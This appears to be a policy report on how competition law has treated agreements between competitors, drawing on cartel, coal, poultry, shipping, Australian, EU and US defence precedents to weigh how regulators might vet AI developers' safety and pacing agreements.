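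In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) adds that the Commission cut all the fines by 20% because it had never before treated a limit on technical development as a cartel.

The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed. It told the companies that they could standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. This cooperation made the system easier to build and use, and each company could still decide how clean its cars would be. More generally, competitors may work together on environmental goals if this helps competition, according to Ashurst's *The car emission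 cleaning cartel or how legitimate technical cooperation can go*.

### The washing machines that Europe approved

In January 1999, the European Commission allowed an agreement among nearly all the companies that made or imported washing machines for the European market. The companies promised to stop selling most of the machines with the worst ratings on the EU's energy label. The stated purpose was to save electricity and so reduce pollution from power stations.

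People who wanted the cheapest machines were worse off, because some of those machines would no longer be sold. But the Commission expected a typical buyer to recover the extra purchase cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also estimated that reduced pollution would benefit society by more than seven times that cost, and said this would have been enough even if buyers gained nothing.

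These figures were forecasts, and manufacturers would probably have made some of the improvement anyway. Still, the agreement had several safeguards. Anyone could check the energy label, the companies kept competing on price and every other feature, and any of them could exceed the efficiency the agreement required.

### Five coal plants

In 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and the government signed a national energy accord. Under the accord, power companies agreed to close five coal plants from the 1980s in 2016 and 2017. The plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. The companies' trade association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) whether competition law allowed the agreement on the closures.

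EU and Dutch law can exempt an agreement that restricts competition if, among other conditions, customers get a fair share of its benefits. ACM therefore compared what electricity users would pay with what they would gain. The research institute ECN modelled the electricity market and predicted that the closures would raise wholesale prices by about 0.9% on average from 2016 to 2021. Across all the electricity used in the country, that increase came to €75 million a year.

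ACM calculated the benefits by multiplying the pollution avoided by a price per kilogram. The figures come from ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen*, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Pollutant | Avoided per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,500 tonnes | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2,000 tonnes | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
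| Fine particles | 100 tonnes | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | Not counted | €0 |

The total was about €30 million a year, less than half the cost. ACM priced each kilogram of nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide at what the Netherlands would otherwise have spent to stay under its national limits. Fine particles had no national limit, so ACM used an estimate of the damage they do, mostly to health.

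ACM left out carbon dioxide because the plants belonged to the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions. If the Dutch plants closed, other companies could buy their unused permits and emit the same amount elsewhere. ACM also declined to count the wind power investments that the companies had tied to the closures, since these did not follow directly from the closures.

The decision drew a lot of criticism, and Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, replied in a newspaper article, *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*. He wrote that ACM had asked only whether the people who paid the higher price got enough in return, not whether the closures were good for society. He said the strict conditions were meant to stop producers from "being able to decide what constitutes a public interest" and harming their customers in its name. He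 added that the government could pass a law if it wanted to trade one group's losses against another's gains.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs still ensured that all five plants closed on schedule. Two economists, Ilaria Noviello and Shaun Tey, have used the closures to try to check ACM's forecast.

In *Anticipating future public policy changes in environmental cost–benefit analysis*, Noviello and Tey kept ACM's tonnages and €75 million cost and changed only the value of the pollution. With the Dutch government's 2018 methods and prices, the benefit excluding carbon dioxide rises to about €106 million a year, which already exceeds the cost. By 2018 the government had also decided that national cuts in carbon dioxide had value, and the EU had begun to cancel surplus permits. Including carbon dioxide raises the benefit to about €375 million, more than twelve times ACM's figure.

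Noviello and Tey also looked for the predicted price rise in their master's thesis, *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market* (2021). They compared daily prices before and after the closures, allowing for fuel costs, weather and other influences, and found that prices were slightly lower afterwards. Closing power plants is unlikely to make electricity cheaper, so something else probably lowered prices, such as more efficient plants coming into use. They acknowledge that they had no comparison group and can't say what prices would have been without the closures. The result is decent evidence against a large price rise, but the study could easily have missed a rise of 0.9%.

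Noviello and Tey conclude that ACM was probably wrong to oppose the agreement. That seems right for society as a whole, but it's less clear as a matter of law, because most of the benefit from reducing carbon dioxide goes to people who don't buy Dutch electricity. Under the test Don described, ACM might have had to ignore much of the €375 million. The test also exaggerated the harm to society in one respect, because part of the €75 million that customers would have lost would have gone to other electricity producers as extra income.

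### The Chicken of Tomorrow

Also in 2013, Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a minimum standard called the Chicken of Tomorrow. From 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met it. The birds would be a slower-growing breed and live for 45 days instead of 40. Farmers would keep 19 birds per square metre instead of 21, and give them more straw and at least six hours of unbroken darkness. The participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought.

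Shoppers would have paid for all this, so ACM tried to find out what it was worth to them. Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014), in *Economische effecten van ‘Kip van Morgen’*, told people how different chickens live and asked them to choose between pairs of imaginary products. The products differed in price, how long the chicken lived, how much space it had, and a few other ways. If a longer life influenced people's choices as much as a €1 price cut, the researchers valued the longer life at €1.

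The welfare improvements were worth 68 cents per kilogram of fillet by this method. ACM added 14 cents for the environment, and nothing for public health because farmers were going to meet the antibiotics target anyway. The total benefit was 82 cents and the expected cost was €1.46. In January 2015 ACM concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption, and the companies shelved it.

The cost estimate is open to question because Mulder and colleagues assigned the whole extra cost to the fillet. They divided an extra 22.2 cents per kilogram of live chicken by 16%, the share of the bird that becomes fillet, and then by the supermarkets' 95% market share. If supermarkets could have charged a little more for the legs and wings as well, the gap between cost and benefit would have been smaller.

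However, the benefit estimate may be too high. People in the same survey said they would pay almost €12 extra per kilogram for chicken with one star from the Better Life label, run by an animal protection society. In 2014 that chicken cost only about €2.60 more than ordinary fillet, yet few shoppers bought it. ACM thought this was because shops explained the label badly. But people may instead have overstated in the survey what they would pay, in which case the 82 cents is also too high.

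The chickens were the third parties with the most at stake, and ACM counted their welfare only as far as shoppers would pay for it. But experts told ACM that the agreement would improve the chickens' welfare only slightly at best, and the animal welfare group Wakker Dier read the analysis as a sign that bigger steps were possible.

During 2016 and 2017 all the chains independently replaced their ordinary fresh chicken with chicken raised to their own standards, although supporters of the agreement had argued that no supermarket could afford to go first. ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) compared these standards with the abandoned one and found that nearly all of them went further. The supermarkets' basic chickens lived at 13.5 to 17 per square metre, below the abandoned standard's 19. Chicken with an independent welfare or organic label grew from 11% of fresh chicken sales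 in 2014 to 21% in 2018.

ACM takes this as a sign that the agreement was unnecessary, and it may well be right, though it was judging its own decision. It also says that progress might have been faster if it had approved the plan, and that the supermarkets may have continued to follow the spirit of the agreement after 2015. If they did, the agreement helped chickens even though ACM rejected it. ACM also warns that other improvements may still need an agreement. In 2016 the Dutch government revised its policy on competition and sustainability, and Staatscourant's *Beleidsregel mededinging en duurzaamheid 2016* (2016) lists both the chicken and coal agreements among the reasons.

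### What separated help from harm

The clearest difference among these agreements is whether they set a minimum standard or a maximum. The washing-machine, coal and chicken agreements removed the worst products or plants and left every company free to do better. The German carmakers agreed not to do better, and the American carmakers allegedly did the same. An agreement that limits safety or cleanliness offers the public almost nothing, because any company can stay at the legal minimum without its rivals' agreement.

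An agreed minimum standard can be unnecessary. It helps most when customers don't care about the improvement, because competition then gives companies no reason to make it. Electricity from a dirty plant works the same as electricity from a clean one, so a company that closed a profitable plant alone would have lost money. Some shoppers care about chickens' welfare, so once there was a label people trusted, supermarkets had a reason to compete on it.

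| Agreement | Floor or ceiling | Would companies have acted alone? | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| American carmakers | Ceiling, according to the government | Perhaps; outsiders already had devices | Probably harmful, but nobody proved a delay |
| German carmakers | Ceiling | Probably; they had the technology | Harmful |
| Washing machines | Floor | Partly | Probably helpful, judging by forecasts |
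| Coal plants | Floor, through a cut in output | Only later; ACM expected two to close in 2017 and three in 2022 | Probably helpful, once the government stepped in |
| Chicken of Tomorrow | Floor | Yes, and they went further | Small benefit at best |

What each company remained free to do was a more useful guide than what the companies said about their motives, which helped little. The German carmakers' meetings began as legitimate engineering, and the power companies would have earned more from their remaining plants while they cleaned the air. The carmakers' engineers left one another free to build cleaner cars when they standardised a filler opening, but not when they limited how thoroughly the cars would clean their exhaust.

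### How well the comparison fits AI

AI developers could easily repeat the German carmakers' mistake. Suppose the signatories of the White House accord agreed at one of their meetings that each company would hire an outside auditor. That would set a minimum standard, but if they also agreed that no company would give its auditor more access than the others did, they would be setting a maximum too, and each company could still truthfully say that it met the standard.

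A pacing agreement is harder to classify because it limits capability in order to improve safety. The coal agreement is the closest match. In both, competitors hold back something their customers want, which leaves those customers worse off, and most of the benefit goes to outsiders. But a closed coal plant stops polluting, while a developer that delays a model for six months may or may not use the time to make it safer.

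The chicken case gives some reason to hope that competition will produce safety features that customers can recognise and want, such as reliability, especially if those features carry an independent label. Competition seems a poor substitute for an agreement on dangers that customers never ask about.

The American decree would be a bad model for AI. A ban on sharing confidential technical information would stop developers from warning each other about jailbreaks, which is probably the most useful thing they do together. The ban made more sense for carmakers, because they had no attackers to warn each other about.

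The benefits of an agreement are much harder to estimate when the risk is catastrophic. ACM knew roughly how many tonnes of pollution the closures would prevent, yet the estimated benefit rose more than twelvefold within five years. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a six-month pause would reduce the chance of a disaster. A wrong decision could also be harder to correct in time, because a dangerous model could do most of its damage before anyone reconsidered. The coal plants would have done about a year's worth of damage if they had run for another year, and the government had more than two years to overrule ACM before the first one was due to close.

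Regulators can also be too slow, though this is perhaps a smaller problem than it looks. The Commission fined the German carmakers seven years after their collusion ended, and a decision that late would be useless for AI. But ACM gave its opinion on the coal plants within weeks of the accord. It could do this because the companies had asked for an opinion and ECN had already assessed the whole accord using its existing model of the electricity market. A regulator of AI agreements could require companies to ask for an opinion, but it would have no such model to start from.

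Secrecy may be the hardest difference to deal with. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has stopped training a model, whereas anyone can see whether a power station has closed, and an inspector can count chickens. The diesel cartel was also secret, and the Commission learned about it because Daimler came forward, which spared the company a €727 million fine. A regulator of AI agreements might need to offer a similar reward, since the signatories would be best placed to know about a harmful agreement.

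## How has advance vetting of agreements worked in other industries?

The Dutch power companies chose to ask ACM about their coal plants, but under advance vetting, companies must file an agreement with an authority or get it cleared before they can carry it out or rely on it. American shipping lines have worked under such a system since 1916. The European Union abandoned its system in 2004, after 42 years, because officials spent too much time on harmless agreements. The systems differ in many details, especially in what happens to an agreement when officials do nothing.

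### Industry codes in the Depression

In June 1933, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. Its supporters thought that cut-throat competition was pushing down prices and wages, and that companies could stop this by agreeing on common rules. Trade associations drafted "codes of fair competition" for their industries and submitted them to President Franklin Roosevelt.

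According to VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933*, the president could approve an industry code only if the association proposing it did not restrict its membership and was representative of the industry. The code also could not encourage monopoly or discriminate against small businesses. The president could add conditions to protect consumers, workers and competitors. An approved code was exempt from antitrust law, and federal courts could enforce it against every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it.

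A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, did most of the vetting. It held public hearings where outsiders could speak, but it had no deadline, and the law provided no special appeal against an approval. A company that objected to a code usually had to break it and argue its case in court.

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, the US government approved more than 500 codes in less than two years, about five a week, so officials had to rely heavily on what trade associations told them. Although the Act was supposed to prevent monopoly, the codes effectively fixed prices and wages, set production quotas and restricted entry, according to VCU Libraries' *National Industrial Recovery Act (1933)*. The first code, for cotton textiles, limited mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. A pacing agreement limiting how long each AI developer could use its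 computers for training would work in much the same way.

It is hard to give a single figure for what the codes cost customers. Prices rose during these years, but the government also devalued the dollar, which would have raised prices anyway. Policy changed so often that Neumann and Taylor's *The Effect of Institutional Regime Change Within the New Deal* divides the period into six regimes to study output and jobs. The codes' effects also varied a lot between industries, and long, complex codes changed companies' behaviour more than short, simple ones.

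The Supreme Court ended the system on May 27, 1935, when it unanimously overturned the convictions of the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn. A lower court had convicted them of breaking the code for New York's live poultry trade, partly because they let customers choose individual birds. The Supreme Court held that Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to turn trade associations' proposals into law, and that the brothers' local sales were outside Congress's power over interstate commerce.

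The Schechter decision is not a serious obstacle to a regulator that blocks private agreements under a clear standard. The Court contrasted the codes with the work of the FTC, which had to hold hearings and make findings that judges could review. The codes' worst feature was that they bound companies that had never agreed to them. If the signatories of the White House accord wrote a safety standard and the president made it compulsory for every AI developer, a start-up could make much the same complaint as the Schechters.

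### Shipping lines

Before the First World War, shipping companies on the same route often formed groups called conferences, which agreed on rates and schedules. Congress investigated and found that the conferences hurt some customers but also made services more regular. In the Shipping Act of 1916, it put them under a regulator instead of banning them. The Federal Maritime Commission is that regulator's successor today.

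Under the Shipping Act of 1916, shipping lines had to file their agreements, and an agreement was illegal until the regulator approved it. Approved agreements were exempt from antitrust law. The regulator could reject or change an agreement that was unfair to customers or competitors, or that harmed American commerce. In 1961 Congress added a public interest test.

Outsiders had a good opportunity to object because the regulator published a notice of each filing and could hold a hearing. By the early 1980s, the companies' supporting statements were public records, and companies could not claim confidentiality for them, according to rules reprinted in the Federal Maritime Commission's *Filing of Agreements by Common Carriers and Other Persons* (2019). The commission also expected companies to justify any agreement that would otherwise violate antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld this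 approach in 1968.

The price of all this was delay. A disputed agreement could wait years for approval, and in the meantime the companies could not legally use it. In the Shipping Act of 1984, Congress therefore reversed the default, so that an agreement takes effect unless somebody stops it. The procedure now works like this:

1. The companies file the agreement. The Act defines an agreement as any "understanding, arrangement, or association (written or oral)", as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-237* (1984) shows, so companies can't avoid filing by leaving it unwritten.
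2. Within seven days, the commission sends a notice for publication and asks interested people for information.
3. The commission can reject a filing that lacks something the Act requires.
4. Otherwise the agreement takes effect 45 days after filing, or 30 days after the notice appears if that is later. The companies can ask for a shorter wait, but it can't end less than 14 days after the notice, according to the U.S. Code's *Commission action*.
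5. If the commission asks the companies for more information, a new 45-day period starts when it receives the answers.

To stop an agreement, the commission has to get an injunction from a federal court in Washington. Khouri, then the commission's acting chairman, told a House subcommittee that the burden of proof is on the commission. It has to show that the agreement is likely to reduce competition and thereby cause an unreasonable rise in transport costs or cut in service. It can bring a case at any time, even years after the agreement took effect. Outsiders can send it objections, but they can't join its court case.

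Companies have a strong reason to file their agreements. Khouri noted that they risk penalties under the Shipping Act and criminal prosecution under the Sherman Act if they carry out an agreement without following the procedure.

The commission has rarely gone to court, and one of its few cases was against an agreement with a large public benefit. In 2008 the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were working together to replace old diesel trucks that polluted nearby neighbourhoods. The commission objected to parts of the plan, mainly a Los Angeles rule that trucking companies hire drivers as employees, because it expected them to reduce competition and raise costs. In April 2009 a judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction, and the commission later dropped the case. The burden of proof probably protected a useful agreement, since the ports could continue while the commission tried to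 make its argument.

The same burden may also let harmful agreements through. In March 2014 the commission allowed the world's three largest container lines to start a joint network called P3. China's competition authority blocked it three months later. Since both governments judged the same plan, either the American test was too weak or the Chinese one was too strict. In 2016 the Justice Department raised concerns with the commission about another group, the OCEAN Alliance. Douglas told the House Judiciary Committee that it still operates, along with two others, Gemini and Premier.

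It is not clear how much these agreements cost customers. Freight rates reached record levels during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the commission investigated and attributed them to a surge in demand rather than collusion. That is plausible, because demand did surge, but the commission had allowed the alliances, so it was in effect also judging its own decisions.

### Australia's public benefit test

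In Australia, competitors can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) for permission to do something that competition law would otherwise prohibit. The ACCC can authorise the conduct if it is satisfied that the likely benefit to the public outweighs the likely harm. For some agreements, it is enough to show that competition would not fall substantially. But Australian Competition Law's *Authorisation and notification* explains that cartel conduct, such as fixing prices or restricting output, always needs a net public benefit.

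Companies must make the case for authorisation to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which publishes most of what they submit. According to the ACCC's *Guidelines for Authorisation of Conduct (non-merger)* (2017), it places applications on a public register, though companies can ask it to keep parts confidential. Outsiders send in comments. The ACCC then issues a draft decision, and the applicants or other interested parties can ask for a conference to discuss it before the final decision.

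The ACCC normally has six months to decide an application. If it misses the deadline, section 90 of the Act (reproduced by Australian Competition Law) treats the application as granted. This puts pressure on officials to finish on time, but an overloaded regulator could let through agreements that harm the public. The ACCC can also grant interim permission while it considers an application. Early in the pandemic, it used this power within days to let supermarkets cooperate on supplies.

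Authorisations usually last for a fixed number of years, and the ACCC can attach conditions. In 2006 it authorised a drug industry code of conduct on condition that companies publish details of the hospitality they gave doctors. The industry association appealed to the Australian Competition Tribunal, which can reconsider a case from the beginning. The tribunal upheld the condition in 2007, so patients, who were not parties to the code, could find out which companies were providing hospitality to doctors.

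The ACCC handles dozens of applications a year and grants most of them. Companies can withdraw or change a plan after an unfavourable draft decision, and lawyers discourage hopeless applications, so the high approval rate does not show that the review is lax. The ACCC also refuses some important requests. In July 2016 four banks asked for permission to negotiate jointly with Apple over access to the iPhone's contactless payment chip, and to boycott Apple Pay during the talks. The ACCC refused in March 2017, partly because it feared the agreement would reduce competition between phone makers and between banks.

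There is less evidence on whether authorised agreements turned out well. The ACCC bases its decisions on forecasts, and usually has a reason to check them only if the companies apply to renew their authorisation. In *Rethinking Green Antitrust*, Tanwar (2023) notes that critics consider the "public benefit" test too broad and dependent on officials' values.

In 2020 Australia gave the ACCC additional powers to authorise agreements during a declared national emergency. In May 2026 a new law extended these powers to other situations that a minister declares exceptional. Both changes suggest that the ordinary six-month review, even with interim permission, can be too slow or too rigid when circumstances change quickly.

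### The system Europe abandoned

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition. But under what is now Article 101(3) of the EU's main treaty, an agreement can escape the prohibition if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restrictions that are not essential to achieving the benefit.
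4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

ACM applied these conditions to the Dutch agreements on coal plants and chickens. From 1962 until 2004, only the European Commission could decide that an agreement met them. Companies did not have to notify the Commission of an agreement, but they could not get an exemption without doing so. An agreement that needed an exemption was void until the Commission granted one.

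The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) reports that the Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases by 1967, only a few years after advance vetting began. A formal exemption required a public notice so that outsiders could comment, a consultation with national officials and a published decision. By 1999 the notice and the decision had to appear in 11 languages. The Commission had no general deadline. An advisory committee had warned in 1961 that the paperwork would distract the Commission from serious cases.

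To cope with its caseload, the Commission adopted block exemptions, which approve a whole category of agreements in advance. These greatly reduced the number of filings. The Commission also sent companies "comfort letters", in which a senior official told them that their agreement looked lawful. By the late 1990s it was sending 150 to 200 of these a year and closing over 90% of notifications without a formal decision.

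Comfort letters were much faster but lacked some of the main advantages of vetting. The Commission rarely published a notice first, so outsiders usually had no chance to object. Companies could not fully rely on the letters either, because the EU's highest court held in 1980 that they did not bind national courts.

In more than 35 years, the European Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. It concluded that companies almost never notified the most harmful agreements. This is probably right, since members of a secret cartel have little to gain by notifying it. The count may still understate what the system achieved, because it leaves out agreements that companies changed before or after filing them.

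Notification also helped some companies avoid enforcement. If a national authority was investigating an agreement, the companies could notify the Commission, and once the Commission opened its own procedure, the national authority could no longer pursue the case. Only 13% of the Commission's new cases between 1988 and 1998 were investigations it had started itself.

Since May 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the four conditions. An authority or competitor that challenges an agreement must prove that the agreement restricts competition. The companies must then prove that it meets all four conditions. National authorities and courts can now apply the conditions too. The European Commission (2026) confirms that the EU courts can review all its competition decisions.

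The European Commission had expected to prohibit many more agreements once it no longer had to process notifications, but a study it published (European Commission, 2024) shows that its own prohibitions barely increased. It issued 127 between 2007 and 2022, compared with 121 between 1988 and 2003. (Both figures include abuses of market power by single companies.) National authorities, including Britain's, issued another 931 in the later period, so the reform did spread the work.

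The Commission's decisions remained slow, taking about four and a half years on average and almost seven for prohibitions that began with a formal complaint. It can order companies to stop while it investigates, but it did so only once from 2004 to 2022. Its 215 main decisions in those years either imposed a prohibition or made companies' promises binding, and none declared an agreement lawful. Companies with an unusual agreement therefore lost their main way of getting formal approval. Most of the lawyers in the study still supported the end of notification, although 35% wanted more guidance.

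In 1999 the European Commission proposed keeping compulsory notification for large production joint ventures, because they are hard to take apart once built. The same reasoning applies to some AI agreements. Two developers can stop sharing jailbreaks if a regulator tells them to, but they can't easily undo the joint training of a dangerous model, especially if someone has already stolen it.

### Voluntary agreements for national defence

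Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government organise cooperation between competitors for national defence. The original version gave companies sweeping antitrust immunity, and the government approved 30 agreements within a year, including some with makers of tanks and artillery shells, according to White & Case (2020). In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a narrower legal defence that companies can use if sued or prosecuted.

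The present procedure appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981):

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and usually delegates the work to a senior official, known as the sponsor.
2. The sponsor sends the attorney general a proposal that explains the purpose and names the likely participants. Talks can begin only if the attorney general approves, after consulting the chair of the FTC.
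3. The sponsor announces each meeting at least seven days in advance and chairs it, with antitrust officials in the room. Outsiders can attend and submit written views, unless the sponsor closes the meeting to protect defence secrets or confidential business information. The sponsor keeps a full transcript.
4. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) approves the certification.
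5. The attorney general has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it couldn't reasonably be achieved without an agreement.

The attorney general publishes this finding, and Congress gets a copy of the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. The attorney general or the sponsor can change or end it at any time, and the companies lose their protection for anything they do from that moment on.

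The protection covers state and federal antitrust law, and both private and government lawsuits. But a company has to prove that it followed the rules, that it acted within the agreement and that the government actively supervised it. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. There is no special appeal against an approval, though a federal court can order officials to release records they wrongly withheld.

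The procedure worked slowly during the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that "national defense" includes the response to an emergency such as COVID-19. The president delegated the power on March 27, 2020. FEMA held a public meeting in May, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on August 17, almost five months after the delegation. The first detailed plan under the agreement, for protective equipment, did not follow until December.

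The Justice Department and the FTC acted much faster, promising in March 2020 to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days. Their answers gave companies less protection than section 708 did, but arrived while hospitals were still running out of masks.

Section 708 is still in force. Congress extended most of the Defense Production Act only until September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but the 2025 edition confirms that section 708 has no expiry date. President Trump used it on June 11, 2026, to let weapons makers work together on shortages. He found that conditions might threaten national defence and delegated the power to the secretary of war, according to the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026). A Pentagon official had been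 trying to launch the agreement since about September 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, so reaching the first formal step took about nine months.

Trump has also used the section for nuclear energy. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* says there are no reports of an attorney general rejecting a proposed agreement, and that courts have published no decisions on how far the protection goes. It suggests that refusals are absent because antitrust officials help shape an agreement before anyone asks for final approval. That may be so, but their early involvement also makes it hard to tell how strict they are. The attorney general must report to Congress every year, yet there seems to be little public evidence on whether these agreements raised prices.

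In September 2026, the president could have used section 708 to start a pacing agreement, but not to approve one that the companies had made themselves, because the defence covers only agreements that the president initiates. Before 2009, starting one would have been difficult, since agreements had to support preparedness programmes and expand production. Congress then changed the purpose to helping "provide for the national defense", which leaves more room to argue that AI developers should slow down to prevent attacks. No court has tested that argument, and the president, who called the danger a hoax, was unlikely to make it.

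### How the systems compare

| System | If officials do nothing | Main test | Who has to prove the case | Are outsiders heard first? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industry codes, 1933–35 | There is no code | Representative association; no monopoly | The association, in practice | At hearings | Only through ordinary lawsuits |
| US shipping, 1916 Act | The agreement stays illegal | Fairness, American commerce and, later, the public interest | The companies, if the agreement restricts competition | In writing and at hearings | Federal courts |
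| US shipping, 1984 Act | The agreement takes effect, normally after 45 days | No unreasonable rise in cost or cut in service | The regulator | In writing, but they can't join its court case | A court makes the decision, and either side can appeal |
| Australia | The ACCC's permission is automatic after six months | Net public benefit | The companies | In writing and at a conference | A tribunal |
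| EU, 1962–2004 | The agreement gets no exemption | The four conditions | The companies | After a public notice, but rarely before a comfort letter | EU courts |
| US defence agreements | The companies get no protection | Necessary, with no less restrictive alternative | Officials make the findings; a company that is sued proves its defence | In writing and at open meetings | No special appeal |

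Suppose the four companies had filed a one-year pacing agreement in mid-September 2026. Under the current shipping rules, it could have taken effect in early November. Under the Australian rules, a final decision might have come in March 2027, halfway through the planned year, though the ACCC could have allowed an earlier start. Under the old EU system, the companies might still have been waiting for an answer when the agreement expired.

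### What could work for AI agreements

A short deadline is the most useful feature to copy from shipping, because AI agreements can change a lot while officials study them. Project Glasswing grew about fourfold within three months, so officials who began a six-month review at its launch would have ended up ruling on an outdated version of the project. Holland & Knight notes that AI's growing role in its own development is also shortening the time between generations of models.

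Even a 14-day wait is too long for a warning about an attack in progress. Developers could instead file the general agreement under which they exchange warnings, as the Frontier Model Forum's members might have done in March 2025, and then send each warning without seeking approval. This would also reduce the number of filings. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator is unlikely to receive 37,450 cases, but it could still receive too many if every routine contract for computing power had to be filed.

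The right default probably depends on the agreement. If two developers agree to add a safety test or delay a risky model, letting them start after a short wait does limited harm, because the regulator can still stop them later. If they agree to drop a test or jointly train a much stronger model, the damage may be irreversible, so they should have to wait for approval. Companies would have reason to describe every agreement as the first kind, so the regulator would need to be able to reclassify agreements quickly and penalise companies that mislead it.

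Australia's burden of proof suits AI better than the one in American shipping. Developers know what their models can do, while a regulator may have only a few weeks to find out, so it makes sense for the developers to provide the test results and explain why they need each restriction. A regulator that had to win a court case before it could stop an agreement would often be too late. In the Los Angeles port case, the judge took about six months just to refuse a temporary order. The regulator could instead have the power to suspend an agreement for a few weeks, with a quick appeal to a court.

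The power to reopen a decision is at least as important as the first review. The shipping regulator and the attorney general under section 708 can act after an agreement has started, which helps when an agreement looks harmless at first. But a five-year term would be far too long for AI. An approval could end after six months or when any participant trains a substantially stronger model, whichever comes first. The companies would then have to show that the agreement was still useful.

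Section 708 lets any participant leave an agreement by giving written notice. Under a pacing agreement, a developer could slow down with its rivals for months and then leave just as it was ready to train a better model. The regulator could reduce this risk by making a longer notice period a condition of approval.

Shipping companies in the early 1980s had to publish everything they filed, but AI developers could not, because some filings would describe working jailbreaks. The rules for defence agreements are a better starting point. Under those rules, officials keep full records, withhold only certain kinds of information, and may have to justify the secrecy to a judge. Similar rules for AI would let outsiders read and comment on what the developers had promised, even if they couldn't see the technical details.

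None of these systems gives the regulator a way to test the claims that would matter most for AI. A shipping regulator can look up freight rates, and the ACCC can ask banks how many customers use a payment service. To decide within 45 days whether a delay would make a model safer, a regulator needs staff who can test the model, or an independent laboratory to do so. Without either, a regulator facing a short deadline would mostly have to rely on the companies' own account.

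## What test should decide whether an agreement may stand?

A regulator with good engineers and a workable deadline would still need a rule for deciding which agreements to block. Governments use several rules, which can lead to different decisions about the same agreement. Three possible agreements between the two developers from the earlier examples illustrate the differences. The developers might agree to skip a safety test, which would leave society $200 million worse off. They might agree to delay a model to fix a dangerous flaw, which would cost them $100 million and their customers $150 million but be worth $300 million to the people at risk. Or they might agree to a delay that fixes almost nothing and leaves society $70 million worse off.

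### Harm to competition only

The narrowest rule, which US antitrust courts already use, blocks an agreement if it harms competition. This rule blocks both agreements to delay a model, because they make customers wait longer for a better one. But it allows the agreement to skip a test if customers never cared about the test.

The rule has advantages. Competition agencies have long experience of measuring prices and market shares, and companies can often predict what the agencies will decide. It also works well if another law covers safety. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats regulation as the main remedy for harm to outsiders and private agreements as a secondary one. Where a pollution tax or a mandatory standard already deals with the harm, an agreement may be unnecessary. But the United States has few binding safety rules for AI models,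 so a regulator that considered only competition would often leave the people at risk unprotected.

### Net benefit to the public

Under Australia's test, the regulator adds up everyone's gains and losses. It would allow the useful delay, which leaves society 50 better off, and block the other two agreements.

It is less obvious whether the companies' own loss of 100 should count, since they agreed to bear it. If it doesn't count, the delay has to make up only for the customers' loss of 150. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb proposed a similar test when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was drafting guidance on environmental agreements. Under its proposal, the CMA would allow necessary cooperation that raised prices, as long as the increase was smaller than the social cost avoided.

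It seems better for the test to count both the companies' gains and their losses. Leaving out their losses fits a power meant to protect third parties, but a regulator that did so should presumably ignore their gains too. It would then have to block a deal that brought the companies a gain of 1,000 and outsiders a loss of 1.

### A fair share for those who pay

EU and British competition law is stricter about who must benefit from an agreement. Customers who pay more or get less because of it must receive a fair share of the gains. Travers Smith, another law firm, stresses that a benefit to the country or the world in the abstract is not enough.

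Suppose this means that customers must be no worse off. The useful delay costs them 150, so they must receive at least half of the 300 in added safety. If only one in five people at risk is a customer, customers receive 60 and the regulator has to block the delay, even though society gains from it.

This protects customers from companies that want to charge them for other people's benefit, but it works worst where the problem is an externality. As more of the benefit goes to outsiders, companies become less likely to act alone and their agreement becomes less likely to pass.

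Both jurisdictions have relaxed the rule a little. The EU now counts some benefits outside the market, but only if the customers who pay substantially overlap with the people who gain, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Britain goes further for agreements that help to combat climate change. Under the CMA's *Green Agreements Guidance*, the benefits to all UK consumers may count in their favour.

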